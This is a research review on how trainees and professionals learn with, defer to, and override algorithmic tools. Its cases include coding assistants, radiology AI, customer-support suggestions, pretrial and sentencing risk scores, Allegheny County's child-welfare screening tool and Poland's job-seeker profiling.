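| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
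| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI check and fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 engineers who sought explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI. The other 12 engineers who used AI averaged about 33%. Those who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so thinking about the code seems to be what matters.

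But Shen and Tamkin did not assign engineers to these patterns, and Anthropic makes no causal claim about them. An engineer who asks about concepts may be more curious or already understand more. One who keeps asking the AI to fix the code may be lost, in which case the weak understanding behind her low score also partly explains her requests. Testing for causation would require telling some engineers to ask only for explanations and others only for code. The school trial came closer, since the researchers decided which students could get answers.

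### Radiology residents

Settling the debate over never-skilling in medicine requires the same kind of test, but studies of trainees do not always include one. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, to rate lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 18. They rated 50 images without AI, 50 with an AI score available at the click of a button, and 50 with the score already on the screen. Their errors fell as they got more help, and their agreement with one another rose from 0.67 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

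Savardi and colleagues treat this as a measure of upskilling, but the improvement occurred while the AI was on. They did not test the residents again without it, so the study cannot show whether anyone learned to read X-rays better.

The study is more informative about deference. The team's expert radiologists considered an error of up to 2 points acceptable. When the AI was wrong by between 2 and 3 points, the residents tended to accept its mistakes, and their errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When it was wrong by more than 3 points, they followed it less closely but were still off by almost 3 points on average.

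Other studies suggest that trainees can learn from diagnostic software. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomized trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with the software scored 52 afterward, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The groups were tiny, and the result would count as upskilling only if the residents took the final test without the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of medical students. Students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays became significantly better at finding fractures, while those who trained with it on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The chest software was also less accurate, so the number of cases may not fully explain the difference.

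### Customer-support agents during outages

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company while it gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour, and newcomers gained the most. After two months on the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. The economists avoided calling this a learning curve because the newcomers might simply have been following the suggestions.

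Software outages, which left agents without the assistant for minutes or hours, made it possible to test whether they had learned from it. If they had only been copying its suggestions, their chats should have gone back to taking as long as before they had the assistant. Chats were not much faster than that during outages one month after an agent got the assistant, but they were faster during outages after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start were faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them were not.

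This is the best evidence here of upskilling at work, but it has weaknesses. During outages, agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant, a bigger gain than the 10% to 15% when it was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made agents faster still, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. The economists also had no data on whether each of these chats solved the customer's problem, so they could measure only how long it took.

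### Why some people learned and others did not

The customer-support agents got finished replies, and those who used them most seem to have learned most. This result does not fit the simple rule that answers harm learning and hints help it. One reason may be that a good reply is an example of the skill. An agent who sends it sees how to calm a customer or which question to ask next, whereas a student who copies "1/2" learns nothing about how to subtract 1/3 from 5/6.

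The agents also saw how customers responded to the suggestions they used, while a student who copies an answer learns at most that it was correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents who never tried a suggestion missed the chance to learn that customers responded well to it.

The agents also kept practicing, because even when the assistant was working, it offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and they adopted only 38% of the suggestions they got. They worked with it for months, whereas the engineers had about half an hour with theirs.

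Whether the learner tries first may matter as much as any of this. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments, everyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, so people without AI could see solutions too, but only after making an attempt. Someone who has tried a problem can compare the solution with her own reasoning and find where she went wrong. In a 2023 study by Kumar and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, students learned more if they attempted math problems before seeing a language model's response.

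### Whether unaided practice should come first

So for a single case, the evidence favors having trainees attempt an answer before they get help and, where possible, showing them the outcome afterward. The residents in Brescia similarly said they would rather see the AI's score after forming their own. It is less clear whether trainees should work unaided for months before they get an assistant. The European endoscopy curriculum left that question open, and these experiments don't settle it because none compared learners who got the assistant early with learners who got it late.

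Novices have some reason to start without an assistant. Asking it good questions takes knowledge, and the engineers who asked only about concepts already knew how to program. A complete beginner may not know what to ask and may only be able to request the answer. However, the newest support agents gained the most from having suggestions early. A sensible compromise would be to withhold the assistant until trainees can make a serious attempt at a routine case, and from then on to provide it for each case only after they have made such an attempt.

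Trainees under time pressure may not stick to that order, and no one can tell from their assisted work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete with no enforced limits on AI. Two users can submit equally good work when only one of them is learning. Yao matched the users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds that admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. Yao did not randomize how people used AI, so the study is weaker evidence about AI's effects on learning than about the value of supervised tests. If a profession waits until the end of training to test people without AI, it can keep out those who never learned, but earlier tests would give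 them time to catch up.

### From mathematics and code to judgment

Fractions problems, programming quizzes and the reading questions all have answer keys, although the reading questions call for some interpretation. Professional judgment often has no answer key, but missing practice should still harm learning. A trainee caseworker who sees a risk score before she reads a family's file no longer has to decide for herself which facts matter, so she can skip much of the same work as a student who copies an answer.

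The safeguards may not transfer so well. The math tutor could give useful hints because the researchers had supplied the correct solutions, but nobody can supply the correct answer to whether a child is safe at home. A tutor built for such cases would steer trainees toward whatever its designers believed. Mis-skilling is also harder to notice, because a caseworker who has picked up a system's bias may never see a result that contradicts it, while a student who has learned a wrong method will probably fail an exam.

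Meehl's objection also applies to trainees, who may lose little by not practising forecasts such as the chance that someone will reoffend. The objection is weaker for deciding what the problem is, weighing one harm against another and giving reasons, which Grove and Meehl's comparisons did not measure.

A supervisor can also assess a trainee's reasons within days, without waiting years for an outcome. In many professions, discussion with an experienced colleague is therefore the closest a trainee can get to checking her answer. But unless she writes down her own view first, as in the DEFT-AI example, she may give the supervisor an explanation she put together afterward to fit the system's answer.

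### Junior work as a training ground

Trainees also need cases to practice on. Many professions start their juniors on routine work, and an employer that gives this work to software could leave juniors with too little to learn from. The studies here have almost no data on whether this is happening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe how many agents the company hired or how skilled the new hires were.

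*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on the spread of AI generally record how people use the skills they already have much better than whether newcomers are acquiring any. According to the paper, AI could therefore erode learning on a large scale without being noticed, since output can keep rising as long as the people who trained earlier are still at work. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves this is happening.

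The customer-support company uses its best agents' chats to keep training the assistant. Those agents came to follow its suggestions more often, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, future versions of the assistant may be worse at solving new problems.

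## Judges: how risk scores are followed, ignored and overridden

The physicians and students in the last two sections often accepted a computer's answer too readily. Some American judges have received risk scores for more than twenty years, and they often override them, more so for some defendants than for others. In the most detailed study of such overrides, most judges made worse predictions than the algorithm.

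### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Before trial, a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime while the case is open, and the judge uses it in deciding whether to release the defendant and on what terms. At sentencing, the score estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the judge also has to consider how serious the crime was.

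Most of these tools are simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found only one in real use that relied on modern machine learning. It cites accuracy figures for six pretrial tools, whose area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The area under the curve is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random defendant who goes on to misbehave than to a random one who does not, so guessing would get 0.5.

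Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how it works in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee looks up the defendant's age and eight items from the criminal record. A formula weights these facts and produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The formula does not use race or gender.

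A second formula then combines the three results with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. Each jurisdiction sets its own version of this formula, so a defendant with the same scores can get different recommendations in two counties. The judge may accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in Dane County. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defense wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favored the signature bond. He used it only to break a tie, which seems sensible if the score is reasonably reliable.

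### Virginia and Kentucky

In 2003, Virginia gave judges a risk tool for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). But the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The state did not get the public safety gains it had expected.

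Leniency toward young defendants may be justified, because youth can make someone both more likely to reoffend and less blameworthy, and a sentencing judge may take blame into account. The racial pattern that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report is harder to defend. Judges' departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been in prison, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption is doubtful if judges imprisoned people who seemed dangerous in ways the score missed.

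A policy change in Kentucky made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), an article in the economics newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, explains that judges there saw only scores until June 2011. After that, they also received a recommendation, but only when the score was below a cutoff. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this change as a natural experiment and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

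McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for mistakes, because she can point to it if someone she released commits a crime. If so, a course on how the tool works would not change this form of deference.

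Lee and colleagues also cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation in favor of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. In *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, Shang (2025) reports that New York City judges do not follow the recommendations and are also inconsistent across races. Even if the tool treats similar records alike, selective overrides can make outcomes less equal than they were before it arrived, whereas ignoring every score would leave them unchanged.

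Public scrutiny also changes how judges use recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterward, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This fits Albright's idea that recommendations matter partly because they protect judges from blame.

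### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran a randomized trial of the PSA. Court staff calculated it for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even. Among first-year cases, the judge granted signature bonds in 705 of the 948 where the PSA was shown and 705 of the 943 where it was not.

That result appears to show no effect, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including when the judge had not seen it.

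| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed, PSA hidden | Judge agreed, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

The PSA made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and the two effects canceled out in the total. The table also shows why agreement is a poor measure of deference. The judge agreed with the PSA 70% of the time without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

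*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the full trial, also found modest changes. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But about the same share of defendants committed new crimes (28% with the PSA and 27% without). The trial found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

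Danser and colleagues offer two likely but uncertain explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail terms also seemed to have little effect on what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently under different terms. If so, even perfect use of a perfect score could have changed little.

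The judge may have been right to resist. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would not have misbehaved. But the comparison somewhat favors the judge because the PSA was stricter. In cases where the PSA was hidden from the judge, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Most defendants do not misbehave, so a stricter rule will make more of these unnecessary bail recommendations even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well.

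In Utah, by contrast, judges' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations mainly by being harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a related trial there in which judges decided from written files. Judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases when they had not seen the PSA and 46.1% when they had. They released someone against the recommendation in only about 5% of cases, whether or not they had seen it.

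*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) criticizes the design of the Dane County trial. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may ignore it entirely to treat everyone alike, and she might rely on it more if she saw it every time. The trial also cannot measure skill, because the judge made the unassisted decisions while using the PSA on other cases, a problem Wang and Baiocchi warned about in trials of this kind. None of these court studies tests whether working with scores makes judges better or worse at deciding without them.

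Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on algorithms. They may be right, but none of these trials gave judges deliberately wrong scores, whereas Qazi's team did give physicians wrong recommendations. Lee and colleagues tested reliance on scores in college admissions with a less objectionable design that courts could also use. They built two equally accurate models that often disagreed about an applicant and randomly chose which score to show. Across 19,545 applications, a more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

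### Comparing judges with the algorithm

In bail decisions, it is hard to tell whether an override was wise. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to evaluate overrides by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detaining anyone with the top score for new crime. Judges overrode the tool in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

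A lenient judge releases riskier people, so more of them will misbehave even if she predicts as well as anyone. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

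Here *M*~j~ is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* released, the share who missed court or were arrested again. *M*~s(j)~ is what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate. A positive difference means the judge predicted worse than the algorithm.

The second term is difficult to estimate because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by using the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place went to judges more or less at random. This meant that the judges saw similar defendants, though they released different shares of them.

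The economists took all defendants below a given score and plotted the rate of defendant misconduct against the release rate for each judge. They fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had released the whole group, including the people they detained. They repeated this for other scores.

The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% among the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up just over 80% of the total. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 16% of those released committed misconduct, the judge's rate would be about 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm's.

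By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

Other goals, such as preventing violence, don't seem to explain the judges' performance. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with violent crime alone. When they weighted each offense by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges also can't appeal to mercy, as Virginia's sentencing judges could, because the law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct.

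The setting is a more serious limitation. These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. The study is therefore weak evidence about judges who listen to both sides and ask questions. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. That may help explain why the judge there did better against the PSA, although the PSA may also have been a worse tool for its county.

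### What the better judges did

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges and the weaker ones overrode it at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. The difference seems to lie in how the two groups used information the algorithm did not have.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the report, such as a threat to a victim. They set money bail more often, while the stronger judges more often ordered addiction treatment or mental health counseling. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

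In a survey, the weaker judges attached much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones cared more about mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay. These are correlations in a small group of judges, and the economists call them suggestive, but they point to habits that a course could try to change.

### Experience without feedback

Years on the bench had no significant relationship with how well a judge did. Grove and Meehl had found much the same about clinicians' experience. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges. But this was the only one of eight characteristics to reach statistical significance, and one barely significant result in eight could easily occur by chance.

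Experience may not help because judges learn so little from it. A judge never finds out whether detaining someone was necessary, and she may hear nothing more about someone she releases, especially in a court where about 60 judges take turns covering the shifts. The cases she does hear about are likely to be the dramatic failures, which are what misled the weaker judges.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps people predict reoffending. In a 2018 experiment, members of the public predicted it about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute this largely to participants learning immediately whether each prediction was right. In later experiments without such feedback, people did considerably worse. However, the descriptions of defendants contained only a few relevant facts, so the task was easier than reading a real case file.

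Courts could train judges in a similar way, by having them predict the outcomes of old cases and then showing them what happened. Only released defendants have outcomes, so the exercise would leave out many of the people judges considered most dangerous. It would also teach only prediction, which is one part of the decision.

A report on each judge's own decisions would be more personal but less reliable than one on mistakes shared across the court. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, but their estimates were still generally too imprecise to identify how well any one judge performed. For shared mistakes, they suggest, for example, teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when setting bail, though they have not tested whether this works.

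### Warnings, guidance and courses

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* describes bail judges as mostly untrained and deciding on the spot with limited information. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had at least learned how their risk tool worked and had a full list of the factors it used, but most of them still predicted worse than the tool. Learning how a score is calculated does not teach a judge when to depart from it, just as the course on language models did not teach physicians which diagnosis to reject.

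In Wisconsin, judges get written warnings. A man named Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, which came from a secret formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to consider such scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

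- the company keeps the method of calculating scores secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population
- its makers designed it for corrections officials and not for sentencing

A judge who reads the list's warning about minorities learns that there is a problem, but not how far to discount the score of the person in front of her. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) recounts the dispute behind the warning. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Critics answered that the comparison can mislead when the two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.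 Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrest records are themselves biased and that COMPAS makes the bias worse.

A judge who must give independent reasons has more to do, because she has to justify the sentence without the score. But if she has already seen a high score, she may just look for reasons that fit it.

More recent guidance mostly concerns chatbots. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and has updated it since. It holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name and advises against using chatbots for legal analysis, but accepts them for tasks such as summarizing text. Under stricter 2024 guidelines in New South Wales, Australia, judges should not use generative AI to assess evidence or formulate their reasons. European Union law requires human oversight of some systems that courts use.

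To protect a judge's own reasoning, the English guidance relies on her to check a chatbot's output, while the Australian guidance excludes chatbots from that reasoning altogether. The Australian approach keeps her in practice more directly, because she must still write her own reasons. Neither approach provides feedback on her decisions.

Judges can also take courses on AI. UNESCO launched a free online course on AI and the rule of law in 2022, and the National Judicial College has offered sessions on AI to American judges. Such courses can teach judges about bias and invented citations, but finding out whether they improve decisions would take a trial like the one suggested for medical students.

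### Personal reasons and equal treatment

Legitimacy, as well as accuracy, is a reason to want a judge to think for herself. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, so if the state jails him, it owes him a reason he can answer. If he missed his last court date because he was in the hospital, he needs someone who can hear that and change the decision. On this view, a ruling is legitimate partly because a responsible person has considered his case, even if a formula would make fewer mistakes on average.

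In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more practical version of the argument. People need somewhere to turn when the data are wrong or their circumstances are unusual, and errors in criminal records are common. Both versions depend on judges listening to defendants. A judge who decides before the hearing and asks no questions gives the defendant little more chance to be heard than an algorithm would.

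One objection to personal reasoning is that it is unfair if the result depends on which judge a defendant gets. Manchanda and colleagues studied 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and matched similar cases. The same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

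These figures probably overstate the problem. Magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so even two who decided at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. The 55% figure therefore probably comes from an unusual selection of cases. The records are also incomplete. The researchers examined a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain, and all of them involved errors in the data, charges elsewhere or details that came up at the hearing. Some of the apparent inconsistency may be magistrates taking account of facts missing from the records, as advocates of personal judgment want them to.

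A short set of rules could reproduce most magistrates' decisions fairly well, but the rules differed between magistrates. A shared score would reduce those differences, though if it overstated the risk for one group, it would do so in every courtroom. Requiring magistrates to give reasons does not make their decisions consistent, because two magistrates can each give a sensible explanation for treating the same kind of defendant differently. A defendant who reads only his own ruling cannot tell that the other magistrate would have released him.

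## Caseworkers: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County and job-seeker profiling in Poland

Judges can depart from a risk score without anyone's permission, but front-line staff in public agencies have supervisors, caseloads and software that records what they do, so rejecting a score can have consequences for them. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, still rejected about a third of a screening tool's strongest recommendations. In Poland, job-center clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories that a computer assigned to unemployed people, according to early figures.

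### The Allegheny score

People in Allegheny County who suspect child abuse or neglect can call a hotline. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), a call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's database and assesses the risk to the child. The screener then either "screens in" the referral, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screens it out.

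The database holds hundreds of items, too many for a screener to use systematically on every call. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool as it worked then, with two statistical models. One estimated the chance that the county would later place the child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would call the hotline about the child again. Both used welfare, criminal justice and behavioral health records for everyone named in the referral. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family.

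If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labeled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener could screen it out with a supervisor's approval. The rule did not require approval to investigate a family with a low score, so it made disagreeing with the tool harder only when the score was high.

The two models predicted whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would call about the child again, not harm to the child directly. Officials decide on removal, and whether someone calls again depends partly on who is watching the family. A screener could therefore believe a score was accurate and still have good reason not to follow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the county did not expect staff to follow the score every time.

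### A fault that showed wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores because database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history were left out. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, and screeners could see the correct records. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what each score should have been and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. The fault created conditions much like those in the physicians' trial with deliberate errors. It would be unethical to repeat that trial with real reports of child abuse.

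The study covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law, such as reports of sexual abuse. The share that staff investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could, but the mix of referrals they investigated changed. Among referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so staff were clearly using the tool, though not following it blindly.

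| Referrals after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label shown | 66% |
| Mandatory label shown only because the score was wrong | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

If staff had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have investigated the last two groups equally often. For families who should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was also about the same whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

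Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the families wrongly given a mandatory label, and they treated inflated scores much like correct ones, except at the top of the scale. The approval rule may partly explain this. Staff may also have feared wrongly closing a referral, which can leave a child in danger, more than opening a needless investigation, which distresses a family.

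Extra caution does not fully explain the result, however. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. Opening a case is another official's judgment and does not prove that a child was in danger, but the difference suggests that the screeners had picked out the right families.

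The study is weaker evidence about other kinds of error. A score was "wrong" in this study if it differed from what the model should have produced. The correct score summarizes records that the screeners could read themselves, so they may have noticed the history that the tool had lost. The study does not show that they could recognize a correctly calculated score that was misleading about a particular family.

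The recalculated scores also reflect some later changes in the records, such as a different adult being named as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of these changes, the tool might appear to have underestimated the investigated families' risk only because officials later learned more. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did. They also cannot tell how much credit belongs to screeners and how much to the supervisors who approved their decisions.

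Staff in the study had learned to screen referrals before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is a question about never-skilling. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), the tool was still in use in December 2022. By then, someone could have worked at the hotline for six years and seen a score on nearly every referral. In the earlier study, 7.5% of referrals had no score. These would have given new staff some practice without the tool, but only on families about whom the county had little information. The county could repeat the comparison with newer staff if a similar fault occurred, or test them on old referrals with the score hidden.

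The Allegheny study did not measure whether children were safer either. If a score helps staff find children in danger, that is a good reason to provide it, even if using it weakens their skill. Before withdrawing the tool to protect its screeners' judgment, a county would have to find out whether children would be less safe without it.

### What screeners knew and what they were not told

Kawakami, Cheng and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed Allegheny's staff to learn how they used the score. Staff weighed it against details the model lacked, such as what the caller had told them about the family's current situation. They also felt pressure from the organization over how they used the tool.

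*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, by members of the same team, reports that staff had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it, and were unsure how to balance the long-term risk it predicted against the child's immediate safety. Most AI literacy courses address a different gap in knowledge. The screeners could have known that algorithms make mistakes and still not known how much weight to give a high score when the child seemed safe that day.

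The screen showed staff a score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the information behind the score might have helped staff notice the fault. But they also point out that staff might have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records, which would have made missing information harder to notice.

Staff may also have corrected some of the tool's unfairness. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that Allegheny's workers reduced the racial disparity that the algorithm would have produced alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, so the researchers saw no sign of the selective overrides that widened the racial gap in Kentucky's courts.

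### Training for critical use

Screeners often can't check their decisions against a clear outcome, as a bail judge can when she learns whether someone she released missed a court date. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) point out that research on how far people should rely on AI usually compares each decision with a known correct answer. That works only if the answer matches both what the model predicts and what the person is trying to achieve. They propose training people for "critical use" instead, meaning the ability to weigh a prediction against information they have and the model lacks. Trainees practice on past cases, get feedback and think about how their aims differ from the model's target.

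In an invented example of such practice, a father calls to say that his former partner leaves their four-year-old alone in the evenings. The record shows three earlier calls. The trainee learns from the notes that the father made all three, that he is seeking custody, and that social workers found the grandmother at home each time. She writes that the child is probably safe but that someone should confirm that the grandmother still lives there.

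She then sees a score of 19 with no mandatory label. If she knows the rules, she can work out that the 19 must be a prediction that someone will call again, because a placement score of 18 or more would have triggered the label. The father probably will call again, so the prediction may be correct but of little use in judging whether the child is in danger.

Suppose the screener phones the grandmother, confirms that she is there every evening and screens out the referral. The feedback shows that the father called twice more and that social workers who eventually visited found the child safe and well. An exercise that graded the screener against the model's target would count her decision as wrong, because the predicted calls came. In training for critical use, she would consider what she had been trying to prevent and whether another call was evidence of it.

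The example also shows two dangers. A parent in a custody dispute may be telling the truth, so a trainee who learns to discount such callers has learned a bad habit, which is close to mis-skilling. Feedback is also incomplete for many referrals, because when nobody investigates, a record with no later reports of harm may mean that the child was safe or that nobody noticed the harm.

Kawakami and colleagues ran a randomized online experiment on child-welfare screening. After quick, low-stakes practice with an AI model's score, novices came to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. The novices explained their decisions by citing details in the case descriptions that the model could not use.

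This result is more encouraging than the physicians', but the physicians had to reject advice that was definitely wrong, whereas the novices only had to become more like experienced workers. That is an improvement only if experienced workers disagree with the tool for good reasons. Experience did not make bail judges any better at predicting misconduct, so it is not a safe standard in every occupation. The novices also practiced without real families, supervisors or a queue of calls, and the experiment does not show how they would decide without a score.

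### Three profiles for the unemployed

Poland's government introduced its profiling system in 2014, when job centers could not afford to help everyone who registered. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight items, including age, sex and time out of work, from existing records. A clerk, officially called a client counselor, entered the rest during an interview. The software then scored the person's "distance from the labor market" and "job readiness" and assigned one of three profiles.

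| Profile | Supposed prospects | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | Best | A limited range, including money to start a business |
| II | Middling | The widest range of programs |
| III | Worst | None of the regular programs, only special ones that job centers seldom ran |

About a third of the unemployed ended up in profile III. The ministry had chosen the scoring rules partly to divide people in set proportions, at first aiming for 60% in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It had not statistically estimated anyone's chances of finding work, so a clerk who thought a profile was wrong could not show that the system had made a bad prediction.

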